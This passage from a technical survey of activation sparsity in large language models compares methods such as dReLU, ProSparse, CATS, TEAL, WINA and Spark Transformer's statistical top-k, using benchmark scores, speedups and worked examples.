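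### dReLU: a ReLU on both projections

Song, Xie and colleagues apply ReLU to the up projection as well and call the result dReLU:

```
h = max(0, W_up x) * max(0, W_gate x)
```

With the second ReLU, a neuron is active only if its gate and up-projection values are both positive. If the gate alone left 33% of neurons active and half of those had negative up-projection values, the second ReLU would reduce the active share to about 17% before any further training.

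Before converting large models, Turbo Sparse trained two 300-million-parameter models from scratch on 5 billion tokens, one with dReLU and one with SwiGLU. The training loss was 3.154 with dReLU and 3.146 with SwiGLU. When only the largest activations in each model were kept, at 80% sparsity, the dReLU model's perplexity was still 28.45, while the SwiGLU model's had risen from 28.48 to 36.28.

They next converted Mistral-7B and Mixtral-47B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which divides each MLP into eight separate experts and sends each token to two of them. After conversion, about 15% of the neurons in the chosen experts are active, or less than 4% of all the neurons in the layer.

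| Original model | Method | Training tokens | Sparsity | Average score, before and after | Speedup over llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ProSparse | 34.6 billion | 89.3% | 38.0, 38.5 | 4.4x |
| Llama 2 13B | ProSparse | 134 billion | 88.8% | 44.1, 44.9 | 4.5x |
| Mistral-7B | dReLU | 150 billion | 90% | about 62, 63.7 | 2.1x on CPU, 4.6x with GPU |
| Mixtral-47B | dReLU | 150 billion | 85% in each chosen expert | 69.3, 71.8 | 2.3–2.8x on CPU, 2.5–3.4x with GPU |

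The two methods' scores come from different sets of benchmarks. All the speedups come from PowerInfer with predictors, and the ProSparse speedups are for the versions without the raised cutoff. As with other models, the speedup is larger when memory is slow. On a phone with 24 GB of memory, the converted Mixtral generated 11.1 tokens per second at 4 bits per weight, compared with 0.5 for the original in llama.cpp.

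The gains are smaller without predictors. Song, Han and colleagues also wrote GPU programs that compute the whole gate and then skip exactly the neurons it sets to zero. Although about 89% of the neurons in ProSparse-7B were inactive, these programs only halved the time for the up projection and cut the time for the down projection by a third, and they did not speed up the gate.

dReLU also suits predictors better than a gate-first program. If the up-projection value turns out to be negative, the program has already read that row of W_up and can save only the matching column of W_down. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) includes a test of dReLU on two smaller models with 4 billion tokens of further training. The second ReLU added little to the sparsity of the model as a whole, partly because a zero in the gate already makes the product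 zero.

### Why the converted models score higher than the originals

All four conversions in the table raised the average score. The training data is a better explanation for this than sparsity, since removing most of a model's activations is unlikely to improve it.

The ProSparse training mix included a large amount of instruction data, which pairs questions and tasks with example answers. Song, Han and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on the same 34.6 billion tokens with plain ReLU and no penalty. That version averaged 41.4, compared with 38.0 for the original model and 38.5 for ProSparse. So the new data probably raised the score by at least three points, and the penalty removed most of that gain.

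Some individual scores also changed far more than the average, in both directions. Compared with the original Llama 2 7B, ProSparse's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 76.0% to 62.5%, while its score on TyDi QA, another reading test, rose from 36.8% to 59.8%. ReluLLaMA's average was only 0.3 points below the original's, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 13.0% to 5.8%, and its MMLU score from 44.5% to 38.6%.

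Most of Mistral's improvement in *Turbo Sparse* comes from GSM8K, where its score rose from 40.2% to 50.8%. After the main training, Song, Xie and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on instruction data that included maths word problems. Mistral's average on the other five benchmarks rose only from 66.1% to 66.2%, and its accuracy on WinoGrande fell by three points. The researchers acknowledge that the models' capabilities still had some deficiencies after training on 150 billion tokens.

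The scores show that a sparse model can be about as good as the original. Neither team trained the original SwiGLU model on the same data, so we can't tell how much the conversion itself reduced performance.

### Preparing for ReLU during pretraining

Researchers at Meta have since switched activation functions during the original training run rather than after it. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known weakness of ReLU, which is that its slope is zero for negative inputs, so a neuron whose input is negative on every token receives no updates and can stay inactive permanently. In their ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters, a large fraction of the gate's rows had shrunk almost to zero. Part of that model's 94.8% sparsity therefore comes from dead neurons, which a developer could delete without selecting neurons for each token. By contrast, Li and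 colleagues had found no dead neurons in the T5 layer they checked.

Their remedy is to choose at random between two functions whenever an input is negative. With probability p the neuron uses SiLU, which lets it keep learning, and otherwise it uses ReLU. For the last 5% of training, the model uses ReLU throughout. They compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained on 80 billion tokens:

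| Activation during training | Activation in use | Validation loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 1.974 | 51.5 |
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.043 | 48.6 |
| Random mixture (p = 0.3), then ReLU | ReLU | 1.992 | 50.9 |

The random mixture recovers about three quarters of the loss that ReLU causes here. It reached 88.5% sparsity in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training that model with SiLU and switching to ReLU only for the last 5% of training gave 79.9% sparsity, and the quality was not competitive. On one CPU core, 90% sparsity made the 3-billion-parameter model 1.65 times as fast.

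The follow-up method lets the developer choose the sparsity level. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, point out that ReLU differs from SiLU for positive inputs too, so a plain swap disturbs the whole model. Their replacement function returns zero for negative inputs and is identical to SiLU for positive ones. They combine it with an L1 penalty. After each training step, the penalty's strength, λ, is multiplied by 1.03 if sparsity is below the target and divided by 1.03 if it is above. This method reaches 90% sparsity, whereas plain relufication levelled off below 80% in their tests.

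In a model with 5.8 billion parameters, 90% sparsity made generation 1.53 times as fast on a CPU and the MLP alone 2.06 times as fast on a GPU.

Shrinking the gate matrix gets past the threefold limit on gate-first programs. The matrix becomes the product of two thin matrices plus a fixed matrix with a single 1 in each row, and the saved parameters are used to add neurons. Unlike the thin matrices in SVDP, these are part of the gate, so there is nothing to mispredict. With this design, the MLP ran 3.31 times as fast on a GPU at 90% sparsity. The full version requires training from scratch. A developer can also fit thin matrices to an existing gate, but the model loses parameters and some quality.

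### Does more training close the gap?

Mirzadeh and colleagues base their prediction partly on training curves in which accuracy drops after the swap and then recovers quickly. But they compared the converted Falcon and Llama models with the originals, which received no further training. A dense model would also have improved with another 30 billion tokens of suitable data, so a fair test would check whether the sparse model catches up with a dense one given the same extra training.

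More training reduces the performance lost to the penalty. At 34.6 billion tokens, ProSparse was 2.9 points behind plain ReLU on the same data. With 89 billion tokens and a slower rise in λ, it was 0.9 points behind. Plain ReLU gained only 0.1 points from the extra tokens, which suggests that by then it had little left to recover on this data. There was no SiLU version for comparison, so its remaining gap to SiLU is unknown.

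Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues compare their sparse models with a dense baseline that continues from the same checkpoint, with the same number of tokens and the same schedule. They train for 100 tokens per parameter after the switch, or about 580 billion tokens for the largest model. Even with this much training, the version with the smaller gate had a loss 0.93% above the dense baseline at a 90% sparsity target. The stochastic 3-billion-parameter model was about as far behind its SiLU counterpart.

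Evidence from models trained with ReLU from the start is mixed. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that SiLU and ReLU reach equal loss in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though SiLU has slightly higher task accuracy. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters and reports that SwiGLU's advantage grows with model size, reaching 1% of the training loss. Some of that advantage may come from gating, since squared ReLU usually appears in MLPs without it. Still, the widening gap suggests that the choice of activation function continues to matter in large models.

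Longer training recovers most of the lost quality, but in matched comparisons the loss remains about 1% higher. This is small next to the difference between model generations. It matters more to a developer of frontier models, because loss falls slowly with compute and even 1% can take much more training to recover. *ReLU Strikes Back* was right that the damage from the swap is mostly temporary, but later results don't support the stronger claim that it disappears.

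The training also costs money, and *R-Sparse* (2025) objects that this puts relufication out of reach for many users. Converting Llama 2 7B with ProSparse took eight A100 GPUs about ten days, and the 13B model took 32 of them for 20 to 30 days. Training on a token requires roughly three times the arithmetic of processing one, so Apple's training of Falcon on 30 billion tokens used as much arithmetic as running the original model on 90 billion. Stage 1 saves 2.5 of 6.6 GFLOPs per token, so the converted model must process about 240 billion tokens to save as much arithmetic as the training used. It would break even sooner if decode is memory-bound and skipping weights saves a larger share of time than of arithmetic. A popular service could process that many tokens, but a person running a model at home would not.

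Later fine-tuning can reduce a converted model's sparsity. Song, Han and colleagues had to keep the penalty on while teaching a 1-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, because sparsity would otherwise have dropped considerably. They also had to weaken the penalty, since at full strength it lowered the average score from 44.7 to 44.3. A developer who converts a model before the final stages of training therefore has to maintain its sparsity through all of them, while converting a finished chat model risks losing behaviour it learned in those stages.

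## Thresholding without retraining: CATS, TEAL and later methods

A developer who doesn't have the budget to retrain a model with ReLU can leave its weights unchanged and treat activations below a cutoff as zeros. Choosing the cutoffs can take less than an hour on one GPU. But because the weights aren't adjusted to work with the added zeros, the model's quality drops at a much lower sparsity than a retrained model's would.

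### CATS: a cutoff on the gate

*CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the cutoff to the gate values. It runs 500 samples of text through the model, records the magnitude of every gate value, and sets each MLP layer's cutoff at the percentile that matches the target sparsity. During generation, it uses the gate-first scheme and skips the up and down weights of neurons whose gate value has a magnitude below the cutoff.

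Suppose the sample text gave just ten gate magnitudes for a layer:

```
0.01  0.02  0.03  0.05  0.07  0.10  0.13  0.17  0.40  1.20
```

For a target of 70%, the cutoff has to fall between the seventh and eighth values, for example at 0.15. (In the models that Lee and colleagues tested, 70% sparsity also corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.15.) Suppose the layer's five neurons have gate values of 0.45, 0.20, −0.10, 0.12 and 0.02 for a new token. Two of them reach the cutoff, so the sparsity for this token is 60%. The average sparsity is 70% only if the new text resembles the sample.

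Because the cutoff applies to magnitudes, a gate value of −0.20 survives and one of 0.01 does not. ReLU does the opposite, which helps to explain why swapping it in without retraining ruins a model. The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks:

| Model | Dense | CATS 50% | CATS 70% | CATS 90% | ReLU, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.9 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 43.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.9 | 64.3 | 61.4 | 47.6 | 35.3 |

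Accuracy losses vary by task. At 70% sparsity, Llama 2's accuracy falls by only two points on HellaSwag but by about 12 on BoolQ, from 77.7% to 65.9%. After 500 steps of fine-tuning 1% of the weights, the 70% sparse models performed about as well as the originals.

This scheme limits the MLP's speedup to 1.5× at 50% sparsity and 1.9× at 70%. Lee and colleagues measured about 1.4× and 1.7×. They also measured whole-model speedups at 50% sparsity when generating text for one user on an L40S GPU, which were 1.18× for Llama 2 7B and 1.21× for Mistral-7B. The limits under Amdahl's law are 1.27× and 1.35×. They ran the test in the Hugging Face library, whose overheads probably account for part of the difference.

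### TEAL: a cutoff on every matrix's input

CATS always reads the gate and attention weights in full, so dropping 56% of Llama 2 7B's neurons skips only 25% of the weights in its layers. TEAL, a method from Liu and colleagues, instead applies a cutoff to the inputs of all seven matrices in each layer, four in attention and three in the MLP. Only the input to the down projection consists of neurons. For the gate and up projections, TEAL drops coordinates of the token's vector.

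TEAL relies on the shape of the activations' distribution. In Llama 3 8B, the values that enter attention and the MLP roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero. The values inside them are closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. For a bell curve and random weights, Liu and colleagues derive the error in a matrix's output, relative to the size of the output:

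```
relative error = sqrt(p − 2 t φ(t))
```

Here p is the sparsity, t is the cutoff in standard deviations and φ is the height of the bell curve at t. The formula gives an error of 9% at 25% sparsity, 19% at 40%, 27% at 50% and 41% at 65%. Dropping half of the entries at random would give 71%. For a Laplace distribution, the same calculation gives 18% at 50% sparsity, so the down projection should tolerate more sparsity than the other two MLP matrices.

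A greedy search sets the sparsity of each matrix in a layer. It starts with all seven matrices dense and tries a small increase in sparsity on each one, with smaller steps for larger matrices. It keeps the increase that changes the layer's output least, then repeats until the layer reaches its overall target, which is the same for every layer. For Llama 3 8B, this takes less than an hour on one A100. The down projection ends up with the highest sparsity, followed by the gate and then the up projection. Compared with equal sparsity for all matrices, the search raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy at 50% sparsity from 62.7 to 63.4.

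These are averages over six tasks, including MMLU and the maths problems of GSM8K:

| Model | Dense | 25% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.0 | 66.6 | 65.5 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.1 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.4 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 73.1 |

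Larger models tolerate more sparsity, but Llama 3 tolerates less than Llama 2. Liu and colleagues note that compressing weights to fewer bits also works less well on newer models, which were trained on more data. Maths scores fall first. At 50% sparsity, Llama 3 8B drops from 49.8% to 38.1% on GSM8K but loses less than two points on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

TEAL is meant for decoding, but tests such as MMLU mostly involve processing a prompt. For these tests, Liu and colleagues sparsified only the second half of the prompt. Sparsifying everything except the first few tokens gave nearly the same perplexity. Including those tokens did more damage, because they receive an outsized share of attention.

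At 50% sparsity with one user, Llama 3 8B generated text 1.63 times as fast as the dense model on an A6000 and 1.33 times as fast on an A100. For Llama 2 13B, the speedups were 1.80 times and 1.45 times. The A100 has faster memory, so skipping weights saves less of the total time.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods at the same overall sparsity. At 25%, Llama 3 8B averaged 67.7 with TEAL and 64.2 with CATS. At 40%, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B was 5.2 with TEAL and 43.8 with CATS. But to reach 40% overall, CATS has to drop 90% of that model's neurons, whereas TEAL spreads the sparsity over all seven matrices. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence for spreading the sparsity, and provides little evidence about whether gate values are a good way to judge which neurons matter.

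### Which quantity to rank by

To see why that choice matters, give each neuron from the calibration example an up-projection value and an output vector of some length:

| Neuron | Gate value | Up value | Activation (product) | Length of output vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| C | −0.10 | 4.5 | −0.45 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
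| D | 0.12 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| E | 0.02 | −5.0 | −0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If the program can keep only two neurons, ranking by gate value selects A and B, ranking by up value selects C and E, and ranking by activation selects B and C. C and D make the two largest contributions to the output.

Cheon and Kang (2025), in *COUNTDOWN*, compared the gate value, the up value and their product on four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The dense Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averages 61.6 on their eight tasks. When they kept exactly the highest-ranked neurons for every token, it scored:

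| Ranking by | 70% sparsity | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value | 47.1 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
| Up value | 57.0 | 51.3 | 42.1 |
| Product of the two | 60.3 | 58.7 | 52.5 |

The gap is wider on GSM8K, where the dense model solves 76.0% of the problems. At 70% sparsity, it solves 68.8% when neurons are selected by the product, 54.4% by the up value and 0.3% by the gate value. Ranking by gate value would have dropped up to about 60% of the neurons with the largest products. This also matters for interpretability, since a list of neurons with high gate values may leave out many that shape the output.

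Ranking by the up value takes no more computation than ranking by the gate value, because the program just computes the up projection first. Cheon and Kang measured 33.6 tokens per second with this method at 70% sparsity, against 24.6 for the dense model. Raising the sparsity to 90% did not increase the speed further, because the program still had to read one of the three matrices in full.

Since the product is computed too late to save much work, Cheon and Kang trained predictors to guess which neurons would have the largest products. Using the predictors lowered the average at 70% sparsity from 60.3 to 44.2, well below the average from choosing neurons by their up values, which takes no predictor. Predictors that work for ReLU models, where a neuron is either zero or not, don't carry over easily to models that require ranking thousands of small nonzero values.

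TEAL ranks entries by magnitude alone. *WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each magnitude by the length of the matching weight column and keeps the entries with the largest products. It can compute the column lengths in advance, so it adds only one multiplication per entry, and its GPU program runs as fast as TEAL's.

### Rotating the token's vector

WINA's score gives the exact size of the error from dropping one entry. When a program drops many, the squared error is

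```
sum of x_i² |w_i|²  +  sum over pairs of x_i x_j (w_i · w_j)
```

where x_i are the dropped entries and w_i their weight columns. Ranking by WINA's score minimises the first sum and ignores the second. If the columns are orthogonal, every term of the second sum is zero and the ranking is optimal for that matrix.

Trained matrices don't have orthogonal columns, but a change of coordinates can make them orthogonal. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthogonal columns and Σ is diagonal. Multiplying W by V gives UΣ, which has orthogonal columns, and multiplying the token's vector by Vᵀ keeps the model's output the same. The developer can build most of these rotations into neighbouring weight matrices beforehand. However, the gate and up projections receive the same vector, and one rotation can make the columns exactly orthogonal for only one of them,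 so the score for the other is still an approximation.

Chen and colleagues also ran TEAL on the rotated model, which separates the effect of the rotation from that of the score. Llama 3 8B averages 73.0 on their eight common-sense tasks when dense:

| Method | 25% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAL | 72.8 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| TEAL on the rotated model | 72.9 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 63.5 |
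| WINA | 73.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 65.6 |

At 65% sparsity, the gain is 3.6 points, of which 1.5 come from the rotation and the rest from the column lengths. At 50%, the gain is one point.

*RoShift* describes LaRoSA, a 2025 method, as instead using rotation to concentrate most of the variation in a layer's token vectors into a few large entries, so that dropping the small ones loses less. LaRoSA does this by finding the directions in which the vectors vary most and using them as the new coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotation raises the leading half of the coordinates' share of the variance from about 50% to 84%. But each layer needs its own rotation, so converting the vector between layers takes an extra matrix, which adds about 8% to the weights in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

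RoShift chooses the rotation using both the activations and the weights. At 50% sparsity, this reduces the average squared error in the outputs of the attention and gate matrices that use the rotation from 2.1% to 0.7%. A rotation based on the activations alone reduces it to 1.3%.

This only works for the token's vector. Inside the MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the result. There RoShift uses a shift. Many neurons have gate values that cluster around some typical level other than zero, and a cutoff around zero misses them. RoShift subtracts each neuron's median gate value m from its gate value g and drops the neurons where the difference is small. Because the up projection is linear, a single precomputed matrix C can restore what the subtraction removed:

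```
y = W_down ((g − m) * W_up x) + C x,   where   C = W_down diag(m) W_up
```

C has about a tenth as many weights as the MLP. RoShift combines C with the matrix that converts between rotations, so the program usually reads only one extra matrix per layer. Across five models, RoShift's average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than TEAL's at 50% sparsity and 3.3 points higher at 60%. Its best speedup at 50% sparsity was 1.72×, on an RTX 5090.

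A neuron that RoShift skips still contributes to the output through C, as if its gate had its usual value. The remaining neurons are those whose gates differ from their usual level on this token. A list of these neurons may be more useful for interpretation than one that includes neurons with a high gate value on every text.

### A fixed or an adaptive budget

CATS and TEAL use a cutoff, so the number of activations they keep varies by token, while WINA and ActTail use top-k, which keeps the same number for every token. With a cutoff, the average sparsity can miss its target. For a target of 50%, TEAL's sparsity was between 47.6% and 48.4% on three collections of text with Llama 2 7B, and CATS's was 43.9% with Llama 3.1 8B.

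In *COUNTDOWN*, Cheon and Kang tested the up value with both exact selection for each token and a fixed cutoff, which allows a fairly direct comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B at a target sparsity of 80%, the fixed cutoff scored 52.8 and exact selection 51.3, even though the cutoff dropped slightly more neurons (80.6%). At 90%, the cutoff scored 2.6 to 5.6 points higher than exact selection on all four models, although it dropped slightly fewer neurons. Letting the number of neurons kept vary by token therefore seems to help, particularly at high sparsity.

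But a fixed cutoff, which only approximates the target sparsity, can also reduce quality. Cheon and Kang had a language model compare the sparse models' chat answers with those of the dense models. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. At a target sparsity of 70%, Llama's win rate was 46.6% with exact selection and 9.7% with the fixed cutoff, which dropped 72.7% of the neurons on this text. Overshooting the target may explain the gap, because Llama's quality falls steeply in this range. With exact selection at 80% sparsity, its win rate was 2.7%. The other three models did slightly better with the cutoff than with exact selection.

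*TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) limits how much the number of kept entries can vary between tokens. For each token, the method computes the share of entries below a TEAL-style cutoff, restricts that share to within one percentage point of the target, and uses top-k to drop the resulting share. With a vector of 4,096 entries and a target of 70%, if 76% of the entries fall below the cutoff, the method drops 71% and keeps 1,187. If only 62% do, it drops 69% and keeps 1,269. WINA would keep 1,228 in both cases.

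The method also gives each layer its own target. Agarwalla and Lin sparsify one layer at a time, measure how much its output changes, and assign less sparsity to the more sensitive layers, which are mostly the early ones. Each cell shows perplexity, then average accuracy on eight tasks:

| Model | Method | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TEAL | 6.92, 64.5 | 7.57, 61.9 | 15.85, 50.2 |
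| Llama 2 7B | WINA | 6.90, 64.6 | 7.34, 63.3 | 10.72, 56.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | TopK-Guided | 6.89, 64.7 | 7.32, 63.4 | 10.15, 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | TEAL | 9.05, 73.6 | 10.49, 69.8 | 24.09, 52.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | WINA | 9.05, 73.6 | 10.52, 69.8 | 27.78, 55.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | TopK-Guided | 9.04, 73.9 | 10.46, 70.0 | 21.55, 57.9 |

TopK-Guided is ahead in every comparison, but only slightly at sparsities up to 50%. Most of the gain at 70% comes from setting a separate target for each layer. On Llama 2 7B, this alone reduces perplexity from 10.72 to 10.25, while the adaptive budget alone reduces it to 10.66. The budget can only vary within a one-point band, so this is weak evidence against adaptive budgets in general. Agarwalla and Lin count the operations saved but don't measure speed.

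Their tests also show a smaller advantage for WINA than Chen and colleagues found. On Llama 3 8B at 50% sparsity, WINA and TEAL have the same average score, and TEAL solves more GSM8K problems (32.8% against 29.0%). Chen and colleagues' GSM8K comparison used a larger model, Phi-4, on which WINA was ahead at every sparsity level.

### Cutoffs based on damage, and a dense path for hard tokens

A percentile cutoff sets the share of neurons dropped in each layer, but dropping the same share can harm the output much more in one layer than in another. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (Paul, Yi and Yang, 2026) keeps CATS's inference rule and changes only how the cutoffs are calibrated. Its method, SATS, sets one limit on the relative error in the MLP's output and gives each layer the highest cutoff that stays within that limit.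 It then adjusts the limit until the average sparsity reaches the target. The last layer keeps its CATS cutoff because the new one harmed text generation.

When both methods dropped 43.9% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over seven tasks was 76.2 with SATS and 75.4 with CATS, compared with 77.1 for the dense model. More than half of SATS's lead over CATS came from one task, WinoGrande. On Qwen 3 8B the lead was 0.3 points, and on Llama the two methods were equal after fine-tuning.

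Paul and colleagues also let some tokens use the dense MLPs. They run sample text through the dense and the sparse model and record in a table, for each vocabulary token, how much the prediction error increases on average when the sparse model processes it. During generation, the program looks up the current token in the table and uses the dense path if that increase is high.

With about half of the tokens on the sparse path, Llama's perplexity on web text was 11.43, compared with 10.59 for the dense model and 12.31 for the sparse one. Picking tokens at random would be expected to give roughly the midpoint, 11.45. On Wikipedia text, routing did somewhat better than the midpoint (7.24 against 7.36). A token's identity therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether it needs the dense path, probably because the difficulty depends more on the surrounding text. The dense model ran at 32.1 tokens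 per second, compared with 35.4 with routing and 37.1 with every token on the sparse path, so there was little speed to gain by accepting lower quality.

### Where quality breaks in Llama 3 8B

Most of these methods have results for some version of Llama 3 8B. The scores come from different sets of tasks, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | What it drops | Moderate loss | Large loss |
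|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | Neurons, by gate value | 46%: 68.1 to 64.2 | 74%: perplexity from 5.9 to 76,000 |
| SATS | Neurons, by gate value | 44%: 77.1 to 76.2 | Not tested |
| COUNTDOWN, fixed cutoff | Neurons, by up value | 70%: 61.6 to 57.1 | 90%: 61.6 to 44.7 |
| COUNTDOWN, exact product | Neurons, by activation | 80%: 61.6 to 58.7 | 90%: 61.6 to 52.5 |
| TEAL | Inputs to all matrices | 50%: 68.1 to 63.4 | 65%: 68.1 to 53.0 |
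| WINA | Inputs to all matrices | 50%: 73.0 to 71.1 | 65%: 73.0 to 65.6 |
| TopK-Guided | Inputs to all matrices | 50%: 70.0, against 73.9 at 30% | 70%: 57.9, against 73.9 at 30% |

The percentages for neurons and for matrix inputs measure different things. Dropping 70% of the neurons based on their up-projection values skips 38% of the weights in a layer, because the program still reads the attention weights and the whole up projection. TEAL at 40% skips slightly more of the weights and loses about two points. COUNTDOWN's fixed cutoff loses 4.5 points, though on a different version of the model and different tasks.

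Published results for CATS near its limit differ. Lee and colleagues report that Mistral-7B loses three points when they drop 70% of its neurons. With about 74% dropped, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 12 points, and Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 28,000, which would make the model useless. The cause of the difference is unclear, but a developer would want to stay well below this range.

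Fine-tuning raises the usable level of sparsity only a little. Liu and colleagues trained about 1% of Llama 3 8B's parameters on 30 million tokens with TEAL's cutoffs in place. Perplexity at 50% sparsity hardly changed, and at 70% it fell from 13.4 to 9.9, still far above the dense model's 5.9.

This leaves many neurons to interpret. Even with exact selection by activation, which no program can yet do with little computation, 80% sparsity leaves about 2,900 active neurons in each of Llama 3 8B's MLPs, compared with 430 if 3% were active. Thresholding also leaves the weights unchanged, so a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts in the dense model still does so in the sparse one.

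## Top-k masking built into pretraining: Spark Transformer and Gemma 3n

Applying top-k masking from the first step of pretraining lets the weights adapt to the missing activations, unlike thresholding a finished model. Google researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way, and it uses 8% of its MLP neurons for each token. Google also put a related mask into Gemma 3n, a family of small open models.

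### Why exact top-k is awkward in training

Sorting n values to find the top k takes on the order of n log n comparisons, and training chips devote most of their circuitry to multiplying matrices, which doesn't help with sorting. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the approximate top-k function in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. The function is tuned for Google's TPU chips and lets the user set what share of the true top entries it should find. Even with that share set to 50%, training took more than ten times as long as without top-k.

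Top-k masking also affects what the model can learn. Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which estimates how a small change in the weight would affect the prediction error. If the mask sets a neuron's activation to zero, small changes to the neuron's weights don't change the output, so their gradients are zero for that token. In the first eight-neuron example, top-3 masking kept 2.40, −1.90 and 0.70 and dropped 0.30. Even if a value larger than 0.30 would have improved the prediction, this token contributes nothing to the updates of that neuron's weights. With 8% of neurons active, the average neuron receives a gradient from about one token in twelve. A neuron that never ranks in the top k receives none, like a ReLU neuron whose input is always negative.

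The output can also jump. If the value 0.30 slowly grows past 0.70, that neuron's contribution goes from zero to full size at once, and the contribution of the neuron it overtakes drops to zero. Gradients describe small, smooth changes, so they don't account for these jumps.

### A gate that reads half of the token's vector

Spark Transformer changes the gated MLP so that its two input matrices read different parts of the token's vector. If the vector x has d entries, W_gate reads the first r of them and W_up reads the other d − r:

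```
h = GELU(TopK(W_gate x_first)) * (W_up x_rest)
y = W_down h
```

The program first computes gate values for all n neurons from x_first. It keeps the k neurons with the highest values, computes up-projection values for only those neurons, and adds up their output vectors. The table counts two operations for each weight that the program uses:

| Step | All neurons | Selected neurons only |
|---|---|---|
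| Gate | 2rn | 2rn |
| Up projection | 2(d − r)n | 2(d − r)k |
| Down projection | 2dn | 2dk |
| Total | 4dn | 2rn + 2(d − r)k + 2dk |

If r is half of d, the last total becomes dn + 3dk. With a = k/n as the active share,

```
relative cost = (dn + 3dk) / 4dn = (1 + 3a) / 4
```

At a = 0.08, the MLP needs 0.31 times the dense computation, a 3.2-fold reduction. An ordinary gated MLP that computes its gate first would get a 2.6-fold reduction at the same active share. The split also raises the maximum possible reduction from threefold to fourfold, because the gate now holds only a quarter of the MLP's weights.

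Spark Transformer builds this MLP into Gemma 2 2B, whose token vectors have 2,304 entries. Because the gate and up projection are smaller, the same number of weights allows 13,824 neurons instead of 9,216, and 1,106 of them are active for each token. The paper sets r to 1,024, slightly less than half of 2,304, because its way of dividing the model among chips required a multiple of 256. The MLP needs 18.1 million multiplications per token, 3.5 times fewer than the original's 63.7 million.

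In short training runs, r = 1,024 also gave the best quality of the values tested. Quality was about the same with 5% to 10% of neurons active, and worse with 3%.

Unlike Deja Vu's predictors, this gate can't miss an active neuron, because its values determine which neurons are active. Cheon and Kang found that gate values were a poor guide to which neurons matter in finished models, but a model trained with this selection method can learn gate values that suit it. However, developers can't easily convert an existing model, because its gate uses the whole input vector. Chong You and colleagues argue that serving a model usually costs more than training it, so pretraining a new one can still pay off.

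### Estimating the cutoff without sorting

To avoid the slow ranking step, You and colleagues estimate where the cutoff should be. They treat a token's n gate values as samples from a bell curve and calculate

```
cutoff = mean + standard deviation × Q(1 − k/n)
```

Here Q is the Gaussian quantile function, the point on a standard bell curve with a given fraction of the values below it. For an active share of 8%, Q(0.92) is about 1.405. If the gate values have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the cutoff is −0.5 + 1.405 × 1.2 = 1.19. This method, called statistical top-k, requires only a mean and a standard deviation, and it slows training slightly.

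The method then subtracts the cutoff from every value and sets negative results to zero. A gate value of 2.0 becomes 0.81, and a value of 1.0 becomes zero. A neuron just above the cutoff therefore contributes close to zero, so its contribution does not jump when its gate value crosses the cutoff. Spark Transformer reports that subtracting the cutoff gave better quality than keeping the surviving values unchanged.

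It also gives masked neurons a small gradient, because every neuron's gate value affects the mean and standard deviation. If a value lies z standard deviations from the mean, raising it by a small amount raises the cutoff by about (1 + 1.405z)/n times that amount, which lowers all the active values slightly. This gradient reflects only the effect on the active neurons, not whether the masked neuron itself would have been useful.

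If the gate values don't follow a bell curve, the formula selects the wrong number of neurons. The table applies the 8% cutoff to other distributions:

| Distribution of gate values | Share above the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 8.0% |
| Laplace | 6.9% |
| Uniform | 9.4% |
| Bell curve, but 1% of neurons have a value of 20 standard deviations | 1.0% |

Moderate departures from a normal distribution do little harm, but a few extreme values inflate the standard deviation and push the cutoff above nearly all the other values. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of values above this cutoff to about 34% for any distribution, which also limits the computation.

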